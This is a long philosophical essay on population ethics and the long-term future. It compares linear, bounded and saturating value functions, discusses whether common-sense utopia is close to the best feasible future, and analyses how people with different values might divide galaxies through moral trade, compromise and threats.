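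Hubinger answers that the multiverse is too large, and our choices too weakly correlated with those on very different Earths, for this to change his conclusion. That is plausible for small projects. If only one Earth in a million decides as we do, the gain is about ln(1 + *k*/1,000,000), which is nearly linear when *k* is a thousand. But when *k* is 20 billion, the gain is about 9.9, whereas the linear estimate is 20,000. A weak correlation therefore matters most for the largest projects. This argument assumes that we should treat our duplicates' choices as if they resulted from ours, which many decision theorists deny.

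### Counting only the difference we make

A more direct way to keep diminishing returns is to apply them only to what humanity adds, ignoring what already exists elsewhere. One of Hubinger's critics suggests valuing the diversity of human experience in our own branch of reality. As people settle more stars, each new life is more likely to resemble one that somebody has already lived, so it adds less. Hubinger thinks it is arbitrary to treat other branches differently from other galaxies, and compares caring about happy humans per universe to caring about happy humans per acre.

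A more serious objection is that such views can prefer an option that is worse for the world by any reasonable standard. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example, restated here in planets. Suppose a fair coin has decided whether ten good planets exist far away, and we do not know the result. Plan A adds ten planets either way. Plan B adds 21 if the coin landed tails and none if it landed heads.

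| Total number of good planets | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 21 |

Both plans guarantee at least ten planets and give a 50% chance of at least 20. Only plan B gives a chance of 21. Plan B therefore stochastically dominates plan A, which means that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. But suppose we value the square root of the number of planets we add ourselves. Plan A is then worth √10, or about 3.16, for certain. Plan B is worth √21 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of about 2.29. We would therefore choose plan A, even though plan B gives the world better prospects.

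Groups of people with such values can also defeat their own purpose. In another of the paper's examples, two donors can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. Each donor wants to be sure of making a difference, so both pick the safe option. Together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives and caused no harm.

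Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences are not purely benevolent, but they do not claim that they are always wrong. Someone might want humanity's own project to be meaningful, as a person might want their own life to be, even if that makes the universe somewhat worse. Such a view is much harder to defend as an account of how good the universe is.

*Better difference-making views* suggests some repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compare its worst outcome with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and its best with the best. In the example, doing nothing yields 0 or 10, plan A yields 10 or 20, and plan B yields 10 or 21. Plan A now makes a difference of 10 in both comparisons and plan B makes a difference of 10 or 11, so plan B ranks higher. But on most of the repaired views, the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available.

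### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The Egyptology objection to the average view is that the lives of ancient Egyptians should not affect our choices. On the average view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because a child with wellbeing 5 raises the average if everyone else averages 4 and lowers it if everyone else averages 6.

Kalle Grill defends a view that adds up the average wellbeing of each generation, so that people in other generations, such as the ancient Egyptians, make no difference to the value of a new life. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that this answers only the most literal version of the objection about the Egyptians. The value of adding a child still depends on other people whose lives seem irrelevant, such as strangers of the same generation on the other side of the world.

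In Forethought's draft, MacAskill answers that on the Saturation View other lives matter only where they resemble the ones we might create. A population's "footprint" is his term for the set of types of experience it reaches. If the background population's footprint overlaps with neither option's, the background cannot change which option is better. The values of populations with separate footprints add up, which almost never happens on Ng's variable-value view. Since each experience reaches only a tiny part of the space of types, most small populations will not overlap. If someone had already made trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, MacAskill thinks it would be natural to take that into account before making another.

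This is a good answer for aliens with very different minds, but exact duplicates of the Earth overlap with us completely. How much they matter depends on how quickly value saturates. If there were a trillion Earths, each with eight billion people who had one experience per second, and those experiences were spread evenly over a trillion types, it would take about four billion billion years to reach MacAskill's illustrative halfway point of 10³⁶ copies of each type. Until then, a new Earth would be worth nearly as much as if the others did not exist.

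If value saturates sooner, the existence of many societies like ours is a reason to build a different type. Suppose *n* societies of one type are together worth ln(1 + *n*) points, and the totals for different types are added. If there are already a trillion societies like ours and none of type B, another like ours adds about a trillionth of a point, while the first of type B adds 0.69, almost 700 billion times as much.

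But a universe large enough to contain a trillion societies like ours probably contains type B as well. Suppose it has a billion of them, and we have 1,000 planets to fill. Each new society of type B adds about a billionth of a point, a thousand times as much as one like ours, and building a thousand of them barely lowers that figure. If both types take the same resources to build, the best plan is to put type B on every planet. In a universe that already has plenty of every type, someone who values variety across the whole universe should therefore fill all their own planets with whichever type is rarest elsewhere, though they would have no way to find out which type that is.

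If the badness of suffering also saturates, pain in distant galaxies lowers the value of relieving the same kind of pain here. Bostrom's objection about torture applies to this view too, although saturation only reduces the badness of a duplicate's pain, whereas Unification removes it entirely.

In an infinite universe, every type of experience may already be saturated, so nothing we do makes any difference. A reader of Forethought's replies raised this problem, and MacAskill accepts in his draft that our world may be like that. His preferred response uses hyperreal numbers, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Each good experience would then improve the world by an infinitely small amount, so we could still rank our options. But any ordinary probability that some type is not yet saturated would outweigh all such improvements, so in practice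 a person with this view would plan for that possibility.

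## One flourishing solar system against twenty billion galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that most people today would call ideal, and they name it common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. In the full description, people can live beyond the Earth if they wish, but Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this future as confined to the solar system when they compare futures of different sizes.

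The affectable universe contains about 10²² stars. A civilisation that settles only one of them loses little if its society there achieves most of the value available, but almost everything if it achieves one part in 10²². In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) guesses that even if humanity avoids catastrophe this century, we should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one.

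### Easygoing and fussy views

On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible future" is worth 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well the future might go. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia".

A moral view is easygoing if a wide range of futures comes close to the best feasible one, and fussy if only a narrow range does. A view counts as fussy if the chance of a mostly great future is below about 1%, given that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. People can still achieve such a future by aiming for it, just as engineers build aircraft even though very few arrangements of metal can fly.

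Many people instinctively think that if everyone has plenty and is free to live as they like, the future is already mostly great, whatever people then choose to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill survey the possible value functions and conclude that very few support this easygoing view.

### Linear views

On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would have about one part in 10²² of that value, or less if some other use of matter is better than a society of happy people.

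Filling the universe is not enough either, because the share of value achieved is the share of resources used multiplied by how well the civilisation uses them. If a civilisation settles 90% of the galaxies with a society half as good per tonne as the best arrangement, it gets 45% of the value, so the future is not mostly great. If its society is only a thousandth as good per tonne as the best arrangement, it gets less than 0.1%.

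Gaps that large exist only if value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, and the evidence for that is better for single moments than for whole planets. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty is enough, because anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should have a fat-tailed expected distribution. This uncertainty greatly raises the value of searching for the best arrangement, but it does not make a mostly great future unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best arrangement is 1.5 times as good as the society people would build anyway, and a 10% chance that it is a million times as good. On average it is about 100,000 times as good, so a linear view gives a civilisation a very strong reason to look for it. But a civilisation that fills the universe without looking still has a 90% chance of getting two-thirds of the best possible value.

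### Staking a good world on a vast one

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, a conclusion many people find unacceptable.

The forum summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a milder version. The choice is between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that intuition strongly favours the certain option. Everyone alive now can live out their life either way, so the intuition cannot just be a wish to protect them.

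In comments at an online symposium, MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism. He added that the problem doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since it also seems wrong to give up a common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size. On a linear view, that gamble has the expected value of two common-sense utopias. His intuition was that a common-sense utopia in one solar system would be more than halfway to the upper limit on value.

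Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless conclude that the intuition is mistaken, partly by comparison with the hedonic treadmill. People expect their lives to be nearly perfect once they get something they want, then get it and find plenty of room for improvement. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might likewise look back on our time with horror and still think their own world far from ideal. This comparison gives us fair reason to doubt our sense of what is "nearly best", but it does not show how far from the best that world would be.

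Moorhouse also warns in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that saying a future has one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value makes it sound barren. Its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real, and could far exceed everything humanity has achieved so far.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing such gambles also has drawbacks. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. Every swap looks worth making. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

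Any theory of how good such prospects are must have at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any certain good. On a timid theory, past some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. If we compare prospects by multiplying values by probabilities, a theory is timid when value has a ceiling and reckless when it has none.

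An example with a low ceiling on value shows how timidity works. Suppose *n* flourishing solar systems are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), so one is worth 0.5 and no number is worth more than 1. The devil's first swap, from one system for certain to ten with probability 0.999, raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.908. The second swap, to a hundred systems, raises it to 0.988, and the third, to a thousand, raises it to 0.996007. A fourth swap would reduce the probability to 0.996006, so even a prize worth the full 1 would not justify it.

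Someone with a very good chance of a thousand flourishing solar systems might reasonably decline to gamble for more. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories also go wrong when the starting prospects are worse. A raffle, for example, might offer a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. An organiser changes it so that a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This looks like a clear improvement. The organiser repeats the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one life from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about this drop from 10% to 9.9% ranks the final raffle no higher than the original, so it has to reject at least one of the changes.

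Timid theories also face an extreme version of the Egyptology objection. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under these theories, a plan that would create a trillion times as many lives as another, with a trillion times the probability, may count as no better. This is because a distant population may already have brought value close to its ceiling in the cases where the larger plan succeeds.

Reckless theories also have serious problems. According to Beckstead and Thomas, they conflict with very plausible principles about when one prospect is better than another, and they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite certainty. The forum essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* cites Vann McGee, who showed that someone with unbounded values can face an endless series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that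 the intuitions against staking a certain good on a tiny chance cannot be maintained in their full generality.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also appeals to introspection, reporting that as one imagines better and better utopias, the improvements seem to shrink towards an optimum. One commenter asked how anybody could find out where this ceiling on value is. An astronomically high ceiling would make no practical difference, so defenders of common-sense utopia need one low enough to affect real choices. But a ceiling that low looks like a failure to appreciate large numbers, and they have to answer that charge.

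### Separate ceilings for good and bad

A view that caps the value of the whole universe can't be easygoing, because so much already exists that the view is nearly linear in anything humanity can do. The only bounded views left that could be easygoing are those that cap the value of humanity's own contribution. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to caring only about what happens inside one bubble rising from the ocean floor, however many other bubbles there are. Such views sometimes prefer the option that gives the world worse prospects, as with the two plans for adding planets.

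Whether bounded views are easygoing depends on how they treat bad things. A separate method totals the goods and the bads individually, applies a ceiling or floor to each total, and adds the results. A joint method subtracts the bads from the goods and applies a single function to the balance. Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and nothing bad. If *n* units of good are worth *n*/(*n* + 1) and *n* units of bad are worth −*n*/(*n* + 1), the separate method gives the mixed option 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and the pure option 5/6 = 0.83. The joint method gives the mixed option 9/10 = 0.9 and the pure option still 0.83, so it ranks the mixed option higher.

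Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural, but it is extremely fussy. A civilisation might fill all 10²² star systems with flourishing societies, except for one system that is as bad as the others are good. The goods are worth almost exactly 1. One flourishing system alone is worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling, and the scale for bads mirrors the scale for goods, so the bad system subtracts 0.5. The whole civilisation is then worth slightly less than 0.5, no better than one flourishing solar system on its own. The bad system makes up one part in 10²² of the civilisation. The same share of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

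Suppose 1% of everything in each solar system is bad and the rest is good. One such system is worth 0.49, ten copies are worth 0.82, a hundred are worth 0.49 again, and ten thousand are worth 0.01. The total falls because the value of the goods approaches its ceiling early, while the bads are still adding up almost in full. A civilisation that could not reduce its share of bads should therefore stop at about ten solar systems.

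The result is harsher if there is no limit on how much the bads can subtract in total. If each bad system subtracts a full point, one cancels the value of a universe of flourishing, and two make that universe worse than extinction.

These numbers depend on what we count as one bad thing, as the reader OscarD pointed out in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. If the unit is a moment, every toothache in a happy life adds to the total of bads. If it is a whole life, a society of very happy people adds nothing to that total, even though they all have toothaches. He therefore finds separate totals quite implausible. His objection is strong because the choice of unit can change a view from fussy to easygoing, and we can't tell which unit to use from our intuitions about common-sense utopia.

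In his discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a related view that someone could hold without any formula. They want their own corner of the universe to be as they like it and the rest to be free of anything morally repugnant. Moorhouse thinks views like this may be less tenable than they appear but are "not totally doomed". In effect, the person has two threshold criteria. A good solar system is enough to meet the first, while the difficulty of meeting the second depends on how much wrongdoing they will tolerate elsewhere. If they will tolerate none, one terrible star system among 10²² is enough to fail it.

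### A single ceiling on the balance

Putting the ceiling on the balance of good over bad makes small flaws harmless. If 1% of the 10²² star systems are bad, the good ones still outnumber them by an enormous margin, and the total is almost 1. One flourishing solar system is still worth 0.5. This is the easygoing view Moorhouse and MacAskill were looking for, but they think it has too many other problems.

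They call one of these problems scale-tipping. A future in which a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of flourishing is worth the same as extinction. Adding one solar system of common-sense utopia raises its value from 0 to 0.5, and adding a few more makes it a eutopia. The million galaxies of misery are still there, and the change affects only about one star system in 10¹⁸. Removing a few flourishing systems instead would make the future much worse than extinction. The total view also ranks the balanced future equal to extinction and counts each added solar system as an improvement, though a small one. The reversal is sudden only because the ceiling is so low that one solar system provides half of all possible value.

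OscarD proposed a variable-value view instead. In the table, the value of *n* solar systems under this view is their average welfare multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), and a bad system is as bad as a flourishing one is good.

| Future | Linear | Separate ceilings | Joint ceiling | Average × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flourishing solar system | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² systems, one of them bad | almost 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
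| 10²² systems, 1% of them bad | 0.98 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.98 |
| About 10²² systems, good and bad in balance, plus one good | 10⁻²² | almost 0 | 0.5 | almost 0 |

OscarD's proposal gives sensible answers in every row, and MacAskill agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. He objected that it still has to ignore what exists elsewhere, that it violates separability, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good. The proposal also caps only the effect of numbers. If some beings could be a thousand times happier than the people of common-sense utopia, the average could be a thousand times higher, and common-sense utopia would again have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future.

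The worry about extinction affects every view that has a ceiling on good and no comparable floor under bad. Suppose the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. Extinction is then better than a future with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being the worst and otherwise certain to be the best. (Moorhouse and MacAskill note one exception, which is that aliens might settle our part of the universe instead and do even worse.)

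Adding a floor brings back the Saturation View's problem with very bad worlds. With a joint floor at −1, a world of 99 bad solar systems is worth −0.99. Someone offers a coin toss that will either add enough good to balance those systems or add any number of further bad ones. The toss has an average value of at least −0.5, which is better than −0.99, so taking it is better on this view. Extreme caution about dystopia seems easier to defend than this indifference to it, but either is a serious drawback in a view whose appeal was that it agreed with common sense.

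### Criteria that multiply

A view on which size doesn't matter can also be fussy, if the value of a future is the product of its scores on several criteria. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

In the toy model, a future's value is the product of five criteria, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. Each criterion averages ½, so the average value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. The percentiles can be calculated because the negative logarithm of the product follows a gamma distribution. The top quarter of futures begins at only 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

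Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile (0.48) as the best feasible future here, although elsewhere they define it as the 99.99th (0.64). The chance of reaching half the value of the best feasible future is 1.6% with the first benchmark and 0.6% with the second. The choice of benchmark therefore determines which side of the 1% line for fussiness five criteria fall on. OscarD asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this model, their value ranges from 0.64 to 1.

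The model assumes that criteria are unrelated, that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another, and that more of each is always better. The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time, using the 99.99th percentile as the benchmark. In the threshold rows, a future is worth 1 if all five criteria reach the threshold and 0 otherwise.

| How five criteria combine | Average value | Chance of a mostly great future |
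|---|---|---|
| Product, independent criteria | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Product, criteria that rise and fall together | 0.17 | 13% |
| Threshold of 0.5 on each | 0.03 | 3% |
| Threshold of 0.2 on each | 0.33 | 33% |
| Average, so that criteria can make up for one another | 0.50 | 62% |

Having many criteria is thus compatible with anything from a 0.6% to a 62% chance of a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying the scores with examples from ordinary life, such as someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression, and whose life may be closer to an average one than to the best one. This is good evidence that a very low score on one criterion can greatly reduce the value of the whole, but weaker evidence that raising a score from 0.8 to 1 matters as much as multiplication implies. The example would fit equally well if each criterion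 only had to meet a threshold.

As described, common-sense utopia does well on happiness, freedom and variety. If it scored 0.9 on each of five criteria, the product of its scores would be 0.59, which is 92% of the benchmark and enough for a eutopia in a single solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may fail on criteria that its inhabitants overlook. The inhabitants might treat digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. Slave-owning societies often did not recognise what was wrong with them, and religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists each see today's world as a moral catastrophe, for different reasons.

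The historical examples are somewhat persuasive. The range of present-day critics is less so, because many of them contradict one another. A world can fail by several rival standards without failing many of the criteria within any one standard. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's review of the series, calls its main argument "surprisingly robust" but finds too much speculation in it about how the future will go.

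The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. If the value of the future depends on many fragile factors, fixing one still leaves the others wrong. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible achieves far less than protecting a future that would otherwise get everything right. MacAskill replied that this is true for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. In the toy model, perfecting one of five criteria doubles the average value to 0.06, whereas perfecting one of a hundred leaves it below 10⁻²⁹. He added that people could work on futures where only one factor is still wrong, or improve all the factors together. Moorhouse pointed out that making the factors more correlated helps by itself, as the second row of the table shows.

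### Averaging over moral views

Someone who can't decide between these value functions might average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with three utilitarian views, each given a probability of one third: one is linear, one has a ceiling and a floor, and one has a ceiling but no floor. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the linear view and on the view with a floor, and −10,000 on the view with only a ceiling.

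The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.533. Having it for certain is then as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The essay gives 54%, which is slightly too high. The linear view barely affects this result, since reducing its value from 0.0001 to zero would leave the average at 0.533.

But giving all three views the same 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying every number in a value function by ten changes none of its rankings, yet it gives that function ten times the weight in an average. We could instead assume that the three views agree on how much worse the worst feasible future is than extinction.

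A third method compares the views in pairs. The linear view and the view without a floor both count every additional bad thing in full, so it seems natural to assume that they give the worst feasible future the same value. This assumption multiplies the linear view's numbers by 10,000. The two views with ceilings give every good future the same value as each other, so their numbers stay as they are.

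The table applies each method to a choice between two plans. The safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

| What the views agree on | Chance of the best future that matches common-sense utopia | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
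|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 53.3% | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 40% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.026% | 167 | 1,667 |

Under the same three views, held with the same confidence, the ambitious plan can be far worse than extinction or ten times as good as the safe one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try scaling the views so that each has the same spread of values across possible outcomes. On their assumptions, the safe plan is then slightly better.

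Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any scale fixed by the best or worst feasible future, because such a scale depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Someone using the extinction-to-best scale would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in every familiar decision, which seems absurd. They therefore suggest, without much confidence, that linear views should count for more than views with a ceiling when all the options are better than extinction.

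They mention a reply that supports the opposite conclusion. Behind a veil of ignorance about what the universe is like, someone with linear values would want influence mainly in worlds where they could create far more value than anyone can here, perhaps infinitely more, and would accept very little influence in a world like ours in exchange.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle moral uncertainty as they handle ordinary risk, by maximising expected value, then giving any credence to a reckless theory makes them reckless too. This begins to happen in the pairwise row, where a person who gives the linear view only a one-third chance would trade common-sense utopia for a 1-in-3,800 chance of the best feasible future. A civilisation that divided its resources among people with different views would not need a common scale, and those who want common-sense utopia might ask for only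 one solar system.

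## Dividing the galaxies among people with different values

Ana and Ben have to divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies between them. Ana has satiable values, which a small share of all resources can satisfy almost completely. She values *x* galaxies at *x*/(*x* + 1), so her first galaxy takes her halfway to the upper limit of 1. Ben has a linear view, so he values his galaxies in proportion to his share of the total. For now, neither cares what happens in the other's territory.

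| Galaxies Ana keeps | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 141,420 | 0.999993 | 0.999993 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999995 |
| 1 | 0.5 | almost 1 |

If Ana starts with half the galaxies and gives up all but 1,000, she loses about a thousandth of her value and Ben doubles his. Ana always loses some value by giving up galaxies, however little, so Ben needs to offer her something else in return. He gains enough to compensate her generously.

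Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists several ways people may differ, including how much they care about a galaxy's location, how soon they want resources and how much they mind risk, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose that two nearby galaxies are certainly empty, and that there is a 10% chance that aliens hold all the others. Without a deal, Ana and Ben each get one nearby galaxy and half of the rest. Ana's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95, and Ben's is 0.45. Ben then offers Ana his nearby galaxy in exchange for all but 998 of her distant ones, which gives him almost ten billion more galaxies. Ana will have 1,000 galaxies if the distant ones are empty and two if they aren't. The trade raises her expected value to 0.966 and Ben's to 0.90.

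The terms also depend on what would happen without a deal. If the alternative is a war that each has an even chance of winning, both start from an expected value of about 0.5, and Ana gains by settling for 1,000 galaxies even if Ben gives her nothing else. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If both would otherwise get nothing, the product is largest when Ana keeps *x* galaxies, where *x*² + 2*x* equals the total number of galaxies. Ana then keeps about 141,420, and each side gets 99.9993% of the value they would get from having every galaxy.

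### Trading on moral disagreement

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his first example, Victoria cares most about farm animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes their moral views, but both think the deal makes the world better. People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send all the money to Oxfam, which they both support.

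Ana and Ben disagree about what an unused star is worth. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom describes suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and regards the wasted energy as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could have used it to support worthwhile lives. Ben sees every empty galaxy as a loss of this kind, but Ana hardly cares about any galaxy after her first thousand.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. This second problem could weaken Ana's position. If Ben suspects that she would never have settled most of her galaxies, he may prefer to wait and move in without giving her anything in return.

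The bargain also depends on how many galaxies it takes to satisfy people's values. Suppose half of the world's eight billion people are like Ana. If they all want the same thing, such as one great civilisation that lasts, 1,000 galaxies can serve all of them. But if each wants galaxies of their own and values them as Ana does, an equal share of 2.5 galaxies brings each person only to 0.71. Bringing all four billion to 0.999 would take about four trillion galaxies, 200 times as many as there are. If one solar system were enough to bring each person to 0.5, fewer than 50 galaxies would bring them all to 0.999.

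### When both sides want everything

Now suppose that Ana has a linear view too, and that she and Ben each think the other's favourite use of matter is worthless. An equal split gives them 0.5 each, and neither can gain a galaxy without the other losing one. They can both do better only if they find something they both value. For example, a hedonist and someone who cares most about wisdom might agree to build a society that is both blissful and wise. If each thinks this society is 60% as good per galaxy as their own favourite, building it everywhere gives both of them 0.6. If each thinks it is only 40% as good, they should split the galaxies equally and each build their own favourite.

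If two people own equal shares, even a perfect compromise can only double what each would have had alone. Forethought doubts that people with linear views will often find good compromises, because each view probably has a very specific best use of matter. People with similar views may even have less to offer each other. For example, two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods may each find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with each other.

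Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how large numbers of people with linear values could gain much more by agreeing to build something they all value. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each cares 1,000 times as much about simulations of themselves as about a flourishing society that everyone values. If each acts alone, they fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves and get a value of 1 each. If they all build the flourishing society instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, for a value of 1,000. With only 500 owners, the same agreement would give each of them 0.5, and they would refuse it. The agreement therefore depends on having enough owners, which is a reason to spread power widely.

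Each owner would do best by leaving the others to build the shared society. One person can block a contract that takes effect only when everyone signs, but if only 90% need to sign, people may hold out in the hope that it will succeed without them. Some might even edit their own values to stop caring about the shared society, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the most promising solution, although a government can spend the money on the wrong things. One of Forethought's examples is leaving huge regions of space as nature preserves, which it counts as having no value. People who share Nebel's view that untouched places are worth preserving would disagree.

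It is hard to predict how many people would have linear values in a very rich civilisation. Once people have satisfied their other wants, they will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they tire of most slowly. That could be helping others, making copies of themselves, or owning more galaxies than a rival. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, which Forethought estimates is around 6% of what their wealth could earn. This is weak evidence about people who own galaxies, but it suggests that great wealth alone does not lead people to give most of it away.

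The timing of a bargain matters for the same reason. Today Ana might trade her claim to distant galaxies for a secure and comfortable life. Once she has that, any linear wish she has left will determine what she asks for in return, and Ben may no longer be able to offer enough.

### Criteria that no territory can satisfy

Chloe has two threshold criteria for the whole universe: no suffering anywhere and no monoculture anywhere. However many galaxies she owns, one miserable planet in someone else's territory makes the universe fail by her standards. The deal between Ana and Ben could also make things worse for her, because Ana might have left most of her galaxies empty, whereas Ben will fill them, perhaps with identical copies of whatever he values most. Ord acknowledges that moral trades can make the world worse by the standards of people outside the deal, but thinks such effects would be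 very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part.

Chloe can give Ben galaxies in exchange for restrictions on how he uses them. Suppose they own half the galaxies each, and she offers him almost all of hers if he meets her criteria everywhere. He should accept if the restrictions reduce the value he can get per galaxy by less than half. For whole planets, the loss might be tiny, because the second-best kind of planet may be almost as good as the best. But suppose Ben is a hedonist whose favourite arrangement yields five times as much pleasure as the next best, and Chloe will let it fill only a tenth of the galaxies. He would get at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of the pleasure possible across all the galaxies, compared with 0.5 if he kept his half and used it as he liked.

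With a thousand owners, Chloe would need a promise from every one. Each could demand a huge payment, because a single refusal would make all the other promises useless to her. If she cared about how much suffering there was, and not only whether there was any, each promise would be worth something by itself. Paying people not to do things also gives them a reason to threaten to do them. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. An owner could plan a monoculture just to sell Chloe a promise not to build it.

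Chloe could try to get a law passed instead. Few people would want the prevention of torture to depend on whether someone can afford to buy out the torturer. A ban on monocultures is harder to justify than a ban on torture, since the people on identical planets may have no complaint. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority. For Ben, a ban on monocultures might remove most of the value of the future.

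Enforcing either a law or a contract would be difficult over such distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* points out that millions of years might pass before the inhabitants of even nearby galaxies learned of a violation and prepared a response, and that each group would prefer to leave the job to another. It concludes that enforcement has to be local. Chloe would therefore need her safeguards in place before the settlers left.

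### Threats and races

Chloe is easy to threaten because she cares about what happens everywhere. Someone with no interest in suffering could announce that they will build a planet full of it unless she hands over her galaxies. If she refuses and they carry out the threat, the universe fails by her standards. Ana cares only about her own galaxies, so an extortionist would have to threaten those directly.

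The damage from carrying out threats depends heavily on the value function. Suppose the threats turn 0.001% of the galaxies, or 200,000, into places of misery. If there is a single ceiling on the balance of good over bad, this hardly matters, but if goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, it reduces the future's value to about zero. On a linear view, the loss is negligible if a galaxy of misery is as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, but it cancels nearly all the future's value if misery counts 100,000 times as much.

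Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. It suspects that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose resources to those who do. But it has not studied the problem in depth, and is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be acceptable to everyone or would last.

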